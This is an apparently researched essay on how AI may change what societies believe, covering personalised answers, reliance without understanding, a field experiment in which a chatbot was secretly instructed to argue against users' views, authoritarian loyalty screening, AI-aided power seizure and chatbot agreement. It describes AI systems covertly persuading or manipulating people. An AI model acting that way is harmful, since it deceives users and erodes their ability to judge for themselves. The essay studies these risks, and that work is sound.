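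An assistant can, however, adapt an explanation without changing the facts. It could give fans of two rival teams very different accounts of a game while reporting the same final score. Bergstrom and Ogbunu reply that neither the technical methods nor the incentives exist to make sure personalised information is true. Their claim was too sweeping even when they made it, since business customers pay for accuracy, but it fits entertainment and free services better. The finding that Grok and Perplexity mostly agree is only partly reassuring, because it comes from fact-checking requests on X, not from private assistants with years of information about their users.

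Kokotajlo predicted almost the opposite outcome, with fewer and stronger ideologies, because the biggest movements would have the most money and data for building persuasion tools. In an earlier paper, *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna likewise worries most about a few powerful actors dominating the "marketplace of arguments". Forethought describes something in between, in which people retreat into AI-filtered bubbles that resemble those of their colleagues, so whole institutions have a distorted picture.

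Wiblin thought that people drifting towards many different extremes would be less dangerous than a whole population moving in one direction, because plenty of disagreement would remain. But Bergstrom and Ogbunu think a society with no shared understanding can't make good collective decisions. Differing accounts of college football would do a town little harm, but it would struggle to decide what to do about its pipes if every household had a different figure for lead levels.

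### Believing without understanding

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries about a loss that could occur even if AI answers were reliably correct. Hila distinguishes two ways a belief can be justified. A person has reflective knowledge when the belief is true and they have access to good reasons for it, like a mathematician who has followed the proof of a theorem. A belief can also be justified because it came from a reliable source, like that of a student who takes the theorem from a good textbook and may have no idea why it is true.

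Hila describes a division of labour, since nobody can work out everything personally. Structural engineers understand the standards for building bridges and can revise them when new evidence comes in. Commuters drive across the bridges trusting that the engineers did their job. Everyone has a duty to reason carefully in their own line of work and to keep evaluating the sources they rely on for everything else.

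On Hila's account, LLMs only pass on conclusions that people have already reasoned out, without access to the reasons that justify them. (Models have since also found results that nobody had written down.) Because the answers are usually right, people lose the incentive to understand them, as when a student gets the solution without learning the method. If enough people do this, fewer can catch a mistake, and errors pass from one organisation to the next. Elise Silva, who studies how people find and use information, raised a related concern in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*: people may lose the hard-won skill of comparing sources for themselves. Silva added that people have had similar fears about technology throughout history, and "we're okay still".

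Relying on a chatbot may be no different from trusting a doctor. Someone who takes a prescribed antibiotic usually can't explain how it works, but by Hila's own standard does nothing wrong, because the patient is in the same position as the commuter. A patient who asks a chatbot instead, with equally good grounds for thinking it reliable, understands no less, and may understand more after asking a few follow-up questions.

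Trusting a chatbot as much as a doctor requires equally good grounds, which a patient may not have. A doctor can lose their licence and has colleagues who may notice mistakes, while a patient usually knows little about how a chatbot arrived at its answer. But testing and legal liability could narrow this gap, which concerns the source's reliability rather than the patient's understanding of the treatment.

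It makes a bigger difference if the doctor also asks the model and prescribes whatever it recommends without working through the reasons. The patient notices no change, but no person involved can now explain why the dose is right or recognize that new evidence has made it wrong. If the model can do both, it might keep the patient safe, but people would have lost an independent way of checking it. Hila's argument is therefore much stronger for doctors, engineers and the students training to replace them than for the public they serve.

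Hila accepts that the trend could correct itself. If reliable knowledge stops growing because too many people have handed their reasoning to AI, those who can still reason from first principles become more valuable, which gives others a motive to learn. But training can take years, as it does for doctors, so the shortage of such people could last a long time.

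## The views that the effect will be small, or will depend on early choices

Most optimists and pessimists about AI assume that it will change much of what people believe. Several political scientists and communication researchers doubt this. Other writers expect a large change but think its direction depends on which tools people build and adopt first.

### Little demand and stubborn opinions

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. They expect most people to keep reading little political news and public opinion to remain hard to change for long. They think the largest political effects are that AI lets groups with few resources produce material and monitor people, and that a state that controls AI development may build its preferred story into the technology.

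AI makes text easier to produce, but this matters less if few people want to read it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that a larger supply of false stories would spread further only if such stories were scarce or people wanted more of them than they could find. Neither seems true. The average internet user reads very few false stories, even though they are usually free and good journalism often costs money. A small, very active group does most of the reading, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are easy to find almost everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Attention is also limited, so a new false story has to compete with everything else a person could read.

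The same paper estimates that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content before people saw as much of one as the other. The figure is so large because misleading content is rare. If someone sees 2 misleading stories for every 98 reliable ones, the number of misleading stories would have to grow 49-fold to match the reliable ones. But misleading stories can do harm long before they make up half of what people read.

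The argument also treats demand as fixed. According to MediaWell, a research service of the Social Science Research Council, psychologists still disagree about whether misinformation is a symptom of mistrust and polarization or helps cause them. If it helps cause them, supplying misinformation now creates some of the later demand for it. The 2023 paper also sets aside the mistakes that chatbots make for well-meaning users, because its authors saw no clear way for these to spread and do serious damage. Yet the invented disease bixonimania spread from chatbots into research without anyone looking for a false story. The demand argument therefore explains why propaganda sites have few readers much better than it predicts what happens when a trusted assistant is wrong.

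Even people who see a political message rarely change their minds. *Don't panic yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) points out that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, although the best studies find that campaigning persuades hardly anyone. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections, and nine new experiments had the same result. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

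Simon and Altay also looked at the 2023 and 2024 elections, for which many commentators had predicted a flood of AI fakes. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta reported that AI had produced less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections. People who wanted to mislead voters mostly didn't need AI, because an old photograph with a false caption worked well enough.

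### Whether this evidence applies to a daily assistant

Counts of viral fakes are weak evidence about what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and believes the answer. Simon and Altay accept that their evidence rules out only strong, measurable effects on elections. They argue mostly by analogy when they discuss chatbots as advisers. Friends and relatives often get things wrong, and people cope. Even spouses rarely argue each other into new political views, so an AI companion probably won't do better.

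The comparison with spouses is a good reason to doubt that an AI companion could get someone to switch parties. The comparison with friends is weaker, because friends make different mistakes, while a popular chatbot can give many people the same wrong answer.

Yamil Velez, who co-wrote *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, has since helped directly test persuasion by an everyday assistant. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot on recent models and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them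 had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden campaign shifted support for a $1,500 monthly government payment to everyone by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

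One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. In the first five weeks, the argument reached only a third of the group, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the argument.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure estimates the effect on the people it reached:

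0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were probably too brief to have much effect, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence that a company would struggle to change its users' politics with a hidden instruction. But the evidence is limited, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested one issue, used a deliberately mild instruction, and did not retrain the model to be more persuasive.

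For collective epistemology, a more important limit is that the study measured support for a policy, which depends partly on values, and its chatbot had to insert its argument into conversations about something else. A resident who asks a chatbot whether the water is safe has chosen the subject and wants to know the answer. People also change their minds about facts more readily than about politics. Simon and Altay note that when Queen Elizabeth II died, people quickly accepted the news because they trusted the journalists who reported it. They also cite studies in which fact-checks reliably corrected false beliefs but hardly changed how people felt about a candidate. So AI could have little effect on votes but a large effect on what people believe about lead or vaccines.

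Politics is a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 American adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to get information about politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that users look for more political information as elections approach, and that they get information from Claude rather than recommendations. These habits limit AI's effect on elections for now, but not its effect on what people know about health, money and science, which they ask about all year.

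### How good and bad tools reinforce themselves

Forethought thinks AI could make a society's knowledge much better or much worse than it has ever been, because of a feedback loop. People with good information and good reasoning tools can recognise which new tools are better, so they adopt those and improve further, while people with bad tools find it harder to see what is wrong with them.

Suppose the town with lead in its water has to choose between two new AI advisers. If the residents' current adviser shows them the laboratory's measurements, they can check both new advisers against those measurements and reject the worse one. If their current adviser is wrong about the lead and they use it to judge the new ones, they may reject the accurate one because the two disagree.

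Forethought sees the same pattern in history, citing the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment as cases where good reasoning reinforced itself. Bad reasoning can also reinforce itself. Cults often make members cut off relatives who question the group, and Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds new feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can carry over. Users also learn what to expect from early systems, which affects what companies can sell later. People may keep using a flawed early system because they have come to trust it, even when a better one is available.

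Effort and adaptation have usually kept such loops in check. Someone who wants to keep a society deceived needs willing helpers, and as the deception gets worse, it provokes more opposition and fewer people may want to help. Keeping knowledge in good order takes work too, which people tend to neglect when things are going well. People also adapt. When information gets worse, they lose trust and find new ways to check claims, and when it gets better, liars become more skilful. Forethought expects AI to weaken both forces, because AI can replace the human helpers and may change the information people receive faster than they can adapt.

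A simple model shows why this matters. Take two towns that start with slightly different tools, and call the difference in how well informed they are the gap. Let *r* be the rate at which the loop widens the gap each year, and *c* the rate at which effort and adaptation close it:

gap next year = (1 + *r* − *c*) × gap this year

If *r* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.4, the gap shrinks by 10% a year, and only about a third of it remains after ten years. If AI cuts *c* to 0.2, the gap grows by 10% a year and is 2.6 times its original size after ten years, even though the loop is no stronger. Nobody has measured either rate for a real society, so Forethought's forecast depends on a judgement that AI will weaken correction enough to make the gap grow instead of shrink.

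The gap can't grow forever. Some things are too complex or uncertain for anyone to know, which sets a ceiling, though Forethought thinks present knowledge is far below it. There is also a floor, because people aren't infinitely suggestible and can often check claims against the physical world or what people in other countries say. Forethought worries that AI could lower this floor by making such checks harder. It also suspects that runaway decline is more likely than runaway improvement, but says it has not looked into this deeply.

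### Choosing a method before knowing its verdict

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, had made a similar argument in January 2024. In *Project ideas* he warned that a society whose ability to find the truth got bad enough might not recover, because people would lack the judgement to choose something better. He developed the idea that August in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, an essay on Forethought's website in which he credits many of the ideas to Shulman. Finnveden thinks that people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but that those who start with poor tools can't tell which methods lead to it.

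Finnveden's most original point is that people may be more willing to accept a method for finding the truth before they know what results it will give. He borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it for people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. People who sincerely believe something expect a good method to confirm it, so they have little reason to object. Once they learn that the results contradict their belief, they may oppose the method.

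Suppose half the town's residents are 80% sure that the water is safe and the other half are 80% sure that it isn't. Before the test, both halves can vote to pay for an independent laboratory, because each expects the result to support its view. After the result, the half it contradicts has a reason to call the laboratory biased, so a vote held then might fail even though the laboratory is as reliable as before.

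The point applies only to people who believe what they say. A utility manager who already knows about the lead would oppose the test from the start. Since Finnveden wrote, people have also seen what chatbots say about many subjects, such as vaccines and the killing of Renee Good. Simon and Altay expect conspiracy theorists to dismiss chatbots as biased, as they already dismiss Wikipedia. Finnveden's advice still works for questions AI has not yet answered, such as what a new law will do.

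He also thinks it matters what AI developers work on first and who gets the results. Developers might keep improving their systems' forecasts and strategic analysis and share these abilities with other important institutions, or they might put nearly all their resources into technical research. If the abilities are powerful enough, he thinks governments, opposition parties and AI companies should get access to them at about the same time, so that they can check one another. He wants institutions with different political leanings to test AI methods, so that as many people as possible have a tester they trust. He suggests laws against AI systems telling different audiences contradictory things, but warns that a law against AI falsehoods could become a political weapon.

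Finnveden calls his case for path dependence less solid than his case that AI's influence on knowledge is important. He admits that being able to imagine both futures may only reflect his own ignorance. A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, gives one reason to worry less about a bad start. As AI takes over more research, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong truth-finding tools quickly, even in a society that had fallen behind. But the society would still have to recognise that it needed them, and Finnveden fears it could not.

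### Small now and large later

The two positions conflict over how large the effect will eventually be. Nyhan and colleagues expect most people's relationship to politics to stay much the same, whereas Forethought thinks it fairly likely that knowledge will become much better or worse than at any time in history. They also disagree about whether people will adapt fast enough, which underlies the first disagreement. Simon and Altay observe that people learned to live with radio and Photoshop, and expect the same with AI. Forethought replies that AI may change things faster than people can adapt.

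Existing measurements don't settle whether the effect will be small, because it could be small now and large later. The evidence for small effects comes from weeks or months of use, mostly in wealthy democracies, and from AI that did little of society's thinking. Forethought and Finnveden are concerned with a period when AI does much of the world's research and advises its leaders.

Small effects can't simply be added up to get a large later one, though. A shift of 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks for ten years would come to about 2.2 standard deviations, which is enormous, but only if the shifts all went in the same direction and didn't fade. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effect was growing, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more often, but their views didn't move further. Hidden persuasion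 doesn't seem to accumulate that way, at least over eight weeks. An experiment on one chatbot could not detect Forethought's loop, which works instead through people's choice of tools and the text that trains new models.

Simon himself expects something like this mixture. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. He and Altay also nearly agree with Finnveden on timing. They cite the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that large technological systems are easiest to shape at the start and become more rigid with age, and they concede that overreacting to AI's risks may do less harm in the long run than underreacting. Their main objection to acting early is that fear of AI can distract governments from older threats to elections,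 such as voter intimidation and attacks on journalists.

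## How an authoritarian state could use AI to make beliefs worse

Governments that already intimidate voters and attack journalists could use AI for the same ends. The feedback loop Forethought describes depends on which tools people adopt, but a ruling party with enough control can choose the tools for everyone. Shulman worries that such a party in North Korea, China or Iran could end up deluding its own leaders as well.

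### From a loyalty score to deluded leaders

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that official doctrine in authoritarian countries already holds that the state must manage information to shape people's opinions and loyalties. He said AI propaganda could also change the ruling party itself.

The party wants loyal officials, so it defines a loyalty index and promotes only those who score high. It then has an AI system raise the scores as far as possible. The system might choose what officials read or hold conversations with them every evening, and it would keep doing whatever raised their scores. Shulman supposes that people who really believe the party line score higher than people who only repeat it. If so, the system will produce believers and the party will promote them. Some years later, the decision-makers will be people whom this process has "to some extent driven mad".

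Suppose the party says the country's tap water is safe. A cynical official repeats this in public but drinks bottled water at home and quietly has the worst pipes replaced. A sincere believer gets a higher score and sees no reason to pay for a test. Once the believer runs the water ministry, they spend its money based on a claim the party invented to calm the public.

The argument depends most on the assumption that sincere belief scores higher. Shulman doesn't say how the party would measure loyalty. An index based on speeches and attendance at meetings would reward people who fake loyalty well, so the party would need a test that a careful liar usually fails. He adds that the ideal official's beliefs change whenever the party wants something different. The highest scorer would then be someone who believes whatever the party currently says. Such a person would have to avoid noticing that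 this year's line contradicts last year's, and would so lose one of the main ways people find out they are wrong.

### Gorbachev and the clerics

Shulman gives the example of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who reached the top while thinking the system was terrible in many ways. Gorbachev wanted to preserve the Soviet Union but would not use violence to hold it together, which Shulman thinks is why it collapsed. A working loyalty index would presumably have stopped his promotion at a much lower rank.

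The economist Bryan Caplan gave the same explanation more bluntly on the blog Econlib in 2010, writing that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thinks dictatorships tend to soften this way. In a book-club commentary on Econlib, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he argues that stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who vastly outnumber the true believers after two generations. Regimes could use AI screening to reverse this softening.

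But someone can doubt the official line and still be willing to kill for it. A cynical official might order troops to fire on a crowd, while one who believed every word could refuse. A test of belief would have caught Gorbachev only because he had doubts as well as scruples. A more loyal leader would also have inherited some of the Soviet Union's problems. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that the Soviet Union was visibly competing with countries that ran things differently and eventually did better.

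Shulman imagines that Iran's ruling clerics take advice from AI and can see that some systems weaken their users' faith, while systems directed to strengthen faith succeed. Without needing an index, the clerics could decide fairly quickly to promote the faith-strengthening systems and restrict the rest, and they would use the approved systems themselves. Shulman expects a runaway shift like the one that made many groups extreme, when members competed to look more loyal than one another.

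Nobody would stop this, because a cleric who suggested that the council keep one neutral adviser would look less devout than his colleagues. If each of them tries to look a little more devout than average, the average rises. People have always competed like this, but they could perform devotion in public and keep their doubts to themselves. Here, they show devotion by using a tool that removes their doubts. By the time the clerics next discuss how much use is appropriate, a year of using it will already have reduced the doubts they might have raised.

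It is uncertain whether any tool works that well. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely moved American voters. But those voters had not asked to be persuaded, while the clerics would be willing users whose careers and friends all pushed them the same way. Shulman also speculates that future neurotechnology could alter emotions directly, so that someone could fix in place a deep love of the 2024 version of Juche, North Korea's state ideology.

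### How quickly doubters disappear

Some arithmetic shows how much screening could change. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose one official in ten privately doubts the party line, so the odds that an official is a doubter are 1 to 9. Officials need four promotions to reach the top, and doubters pass each one only some fraction *r* as often as believers do:

odds after four promotions = (1/9) × *r*⁴

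If doubters pass ordinary human vetting 80% as often as believers, the odds that someone at the top is a doubter fall to (1/9) × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.0455. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the doubters' share, 0.0455 / 1.0455, or about 4.4%. If AI screening cuts the relative pass rate to 20%, the odds fall to (1/9) × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.00018, and about 0.02% of those at the top are doubters.

Doubters make up one in 23 of the remaining officials with human vetting and about one in 5,600 with AI. If the party fills a 25-member ruling committee at random from those officials, the chance of including at least one doubter is about 67% with human vetting and 0.4% with AI. The test doesn't have to be very good at any single stage, because a doubter has to get through all four.

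Caplan had already made a similar argument about genetic testing. In a passage he reprinted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* (Bet On It), he imagines a party that excludes people with a genetic tendency towards critical thinking, or a state that breeds loyal citizens. Before long, he says, "closet skeptics" would be extremely unlikely to take over.

The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in how easy doubters are to catch. Suppose one doubter in ten lies well enough to pass the screening as often as believers do. These liars are 1% of officials at the start, and doubters end up as about 1.1% of those at the top. That is about sixty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of them are expert liars. A party that relies on the index may be less suspicious of them than it would have been without it.

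The model also covers only promotion, whereas the AI Shulman describes would change people's minds too. If vetting stays at 80% but AI converts half the remaining doubters after each promotion, about 0.3% of those at the top still doubt. A regime would not need to be good at both vetting and persuasion, because either can partly make up for weakness in the other.

Other omissions make the shares harder to interpret. A frightened doubter on a committee may stay silent, and the committee then decides as if the doubter weren't there. The officials who question the party's story may also be the ones who notice implausible harvest figures, so removing them could make the party less competent. And in the model, people reach the top by promotion, which fits the Soviet Union and China much better than North Korea, where the leader's son inherits power and a loyalty index could fill only the offices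 around him with believers.

### What the rulers themselves believe

A state might deceive only the public. For example, its leaders might know that the water contains lead but issue a notice calling it safe. They could use AI to make the notice more convincing and to find the people who doubt it. But the leaders get their information from officials who read the same notices and risk punishment for contradicting them, so the leaders' own information gets worse as the deception becomes more effective.

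In Shulman's scenario, the rulers also end up deceiving themselves, through promotion or through rivalry over who is most devout. Forethought describes how this could happen without either. Powerful states and companies fill public sources with distortions, then train their own AI systems on those sources. Even those who think they control the story become "increasingly unable to see clearly". A minister could ask the government's own model about the water and receive the ministry's old propaganda as advice.

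Forethought says in a footnote that elites might instead keep very good information for themselves and keep everyone else confused indefinitely, because it suits them. Forethought is unsure whether this is more or less likely, or more or less worrying, than rulers fooling themselves. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gives some reasons to expect a large gap between what powerful people and everyone else can work out. Governments and big companies hold far more data, and they may keep the best models private. Someone with enough money could also set millions of AI copies to work on a question, whereas today even a billionaire has to wait for human researchers.

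Rulers with private, accurate AI would largely solve their problem of getting reliable information. Shulman imagines this kind of adviser warning China's leaders about COVID-19, and hopes the technology could stop a pandemic. It might also let a dictatorship govern competently while its people believe falsehoods.

Rulers who deceive themselves are probably more dangerous in the short run, since they can blunder into a war or miss an epidemic. But such mistakes weaken a regime. Rulers with accurate beliefs can avoid them and may stay in power longer, so they could be worse for the people they deceive.

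This arrangement may also be hard to sustain. A single dictator can exempt himself from the loyalty tests, but if an Iranian cleric's rivals caught him consulting an honest adviser, they could use it against him. Future rulers may also distrust the accurate system if they get access to it only after twenty years of screening for belief. A regime could then go from well-informed rulers to deluded ones in a single generation, without anyone deciding on it.

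### Why one imposed error can be worse than many private ones

Wiblin pointed out that people who use AI to harden their own views will still disagree with each other, whereas a government such as Iran's could use AI to radicalise its whole population at once.

The number of people who are wrong may be the same in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a country has five communities that each get their facts from a different source, and that each source has a 30% chance of being wrong about whether the water is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

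0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If a ministry with the same 30% chance of error sets everyone's beliefs, there is a 30% chance that all five people are wrong and nobody has a reason to pay for a test. The average person is wrong equally often in both countries, but in the first, somebody almost always has the right answer and a reason to test it.

Real communities share many sources, so the true gap is smaller. One community being right also helps little if the others won't listen to it. And a central authority can be right more often than the groups it overrules, as a health ministry may be about vaccines. In that case, people's beliefs will be more accurate on average under its control. But the ministry's mistakes will be harder to correct, because fewer people are in a position to notice them, and a state that enforces an official line may imprison those who do.

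### Why it could last

Past totalitarian regimes, which demanded obedience in nearly every part of life, eventually fell or relaxed. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan asked whether that was bound to happen. In the highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin's death, that China let people live fairly normal lives after Mao's, and that Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years of taking power. Such regimes don't threaten humanity's long-term future if they are short-lived by nature, but these ones may merely have been unlucky, in which case later dictators could learn from them.

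Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession. He argues that a regime could keep future leaders loyal by isolating them from the outside world, but that as long as freer countries exist, isolation would make it fall dangerously behind them. It therefore has to expose possible successors to ideas that weaken their commitment. He concludes that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". A loyalty index that worked would help solve it, because officials could study foreign science while AI monitored them for any loss of faith.

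AI could also help more directly to keep a totalitarian regime in power. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists three forces that have brought such regimes down: foreign rivals, resistance at home and failed succession. A dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, instructed to pursue the same goals after his death. Error-correcting software and many copies of the system could keep those goals from changing.

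Caplan put the probability that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. He thinks it depends heavily on whether rival countries survive. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, his estimate drops to 0.1%, and if only one is left, it rises to 25%. 80,000 Hours made its own rough calculation for the next century or so:

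25% (technology makes it possible) × 25% (someone tries) × 5% (they succeed) ≈ 0.3%

These are guesses, as both sources say, and they measure somewhat different things. The result also depends heavily on the last number, since a 50% chance of success would bring the total to about 3%. 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and resistance depends on people understanding what is happening.

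In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar warns of three ways a few people could gain control: seizing power with AI, becoming so rich that they can bypass existing institutions, and "epistemic interference", which erodes most people's ability to see what is happening and act together. Each makes the others easier. She is writing largely about countries that are now democracies, so her argument also applies to places with no ruling party to begin with.

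Qureshi objects that almost nobody wants a seizure of power, so the majority should be able to stop it. Hadshar answers that people will increasingly rely on AI to tell them what deserves their attention, because events will move too fast to follow otherwise. Whoever controls that AI can hide a seizure of power or distract people from it. She points out that a few soldiers have sometimes taken over a country by convincing everyone, including the rest of the army, that they had already won. She is more worried about subtle bias, because people might stop using an AI that was obviously biased. Later, when AI does most of the work and the fighting, people who discovered the seizure would have no jobs to strike from and little hope of a successful revolt.

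Hadshar adds that if one power came to dominate the world, no rival could conquer it or show its people a better way to live. Even several powers might lock in their control if AI could enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world's resources, though she isn't sure that is technically possible.

A sceptical forum post, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, questions why rulers would keep a population of docile subjects for thousands of years if machines could do everything the rulers want. This is a reasonable doubt about rulers who see clearly and pursue their own interests. It has less force against rulers who sincerely believe in the system, since they would maintain it even if it did them no good.

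### What might prevent it

When Wiblin asked what could be done, Shulman made two suggestions. The first is to study how AI can distort a regime's own beliefs and explain the danger to its leaders. Few leaders want to be fooled themselves, even if they want to deceive their people, and Shulman hopes a warning could stop them from believing their own propaganda. He admits there may be little anyone can do about a regime that is already strongly committed to its delusions.

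The warning would have to arrive early, while the leaders can still recognise it as true. It would probably work better on a dictator, who can act on it alone, than on Iran's clerics, who might all understand the problem but not dare to act first. A leader who heeds the warning may keep an accurate AI system for himself and go on deceiving everyone else, which would make a disastrous blunder less likely but could help the regime survive. Giving the warning may still be worthwhile where the blunder could be a nuclear war or a pandemic, because those would harm people far beyond the country's borders.

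Shulman's second suggestion is that developers in freer countries should not supply models for this purpose, for example by refusing North Korea access to models for making propaganda. Many customers use a powerful model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can cut them off. This would deprive a regime of the best systems only while it has no good substitute. The regime could try to build its own, but whether a state can make a capable model that also follows the official line is a separate technical question.

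Keeping AI away from dictators everywhere might take strong international institutions, which 80,000 Hours thinks may be needed against several global dangers. Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that people who turn to world government for protection from catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. He estimates that the risk of totalitarianism is 250 times higher if only one country remains than if there are as many as today. But governments can agree on controls, such as refusing to sell AI to North Korea, without forming a world government.

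Hadshar would rather strengthen the people who could resist. Qureshi's summary of their interview mentions AI tools that help people understand what is happening, and access to the best systems for several branches of government, so that no single branch has an advantage. Hadshar acknowledges that tools to help citizens organise could also help people plan a coup.

Shulman sees open-weight models as a problem for his second suggestion. Once a very advanced one is public, any dictatorship can retrain it to defend the official line, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account. He called this the more challenging issue and said it also arises with many other possible misuses of AI, including bioterrorism.

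## Do AI systems agree with one another, and are they right?

Retraining an open-weight model to defend an official line changes the answers it would otherwise give. Optimists such as Matthews and Williams expect those original answers to be similar across companies' models and mostly true. Researchers have tested both expectations, largely in 2026.

### How often chatbots give the same answer

Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, tested whether people in Cairo, New Delhi and Beijing get different answers from AI. She wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and in each of the other five languages, which produced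 810 answers.

Most of the models' answers were strikingly similar. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, although many people around the world think it does. They often declined to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else, but when they answered, they typically strongly agreed, as only 12% of the people surveyed did. The main exception was that DeepSeek, in Chinese, tended to discourage users from attending a protest. Some differences that looked cultural were probably due to chance. For example, ChatGPT in Chinese ranked good manners high among the qualities children should have, which fits a cultural stereotype, but DeepSeek in Chinese repeatedly chose tolerance.

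Piper noticed that Claude reasoned in English before translating its reply, which may explain some of the uniformity. If so, asking the same chatbot again in another language does little to check its first answer.

These questions are about values and advice, so they have no answer key. The models agreed on matters that divide people, which shows that training can produce agreement even where there is no fact to agree on. Piper thinks the models are right about girls' education, but not because three chatbots said so.

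*@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On posts that both rated, the two gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. But the fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0% of the time, so no chatbot could have agreed with all of them.

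A newer comparison, Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), found more agreement. It sampled 600 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, split evenly among posts that Grok had called true, false and mixed. A Perplexity model then judged the same posts. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" ratings and 79.8% of its "false" ones, so the two systems disagreed on roughly one in five or six of these posts. Agreement was higher than in the earlier comparison partly because these figures exclude posts that Grok rated mixed. Of the 167 mixed posts that Perplexity could resolve, it called 100 accurate.

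That user would rarely have found a third opinion. On X, volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, and rate each other's. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the posts people asked Grok about had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% displayed one. *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and the posts that attract notes. Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers. The easiest way to check one chatbot is therefore often to ask another, but how much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes.

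### What a second opinion is worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called his jury theorem. Suppose several equally skilled people vote on a question that has a right answer, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as more people vote.

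Suppose a resident asks five chatbots whether the town's water exceeds the legal limit for lead, and each gets 80% of such yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

But if all five rely on the same newspaper report, they are right or wrong together, and asking five is no better than asking one. If they share one source half the time and work separately the other half, the majority is correct 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 80% = 87% of the time.

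| How the five make mistakes | Chance the majority is right | Chance a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 99.9% |
| Together half the time | 87% | 85% |
| Always together | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, a unanimous answer is slightly less reliable than the average majority. When all five agree, they have probably relied on the shared source, which is right only 80% of the time. When they disagree, they must have worked separately, and the majority is right about 91% of the time. So the resident of this invented town should trust a split vote more than a unanimous one.

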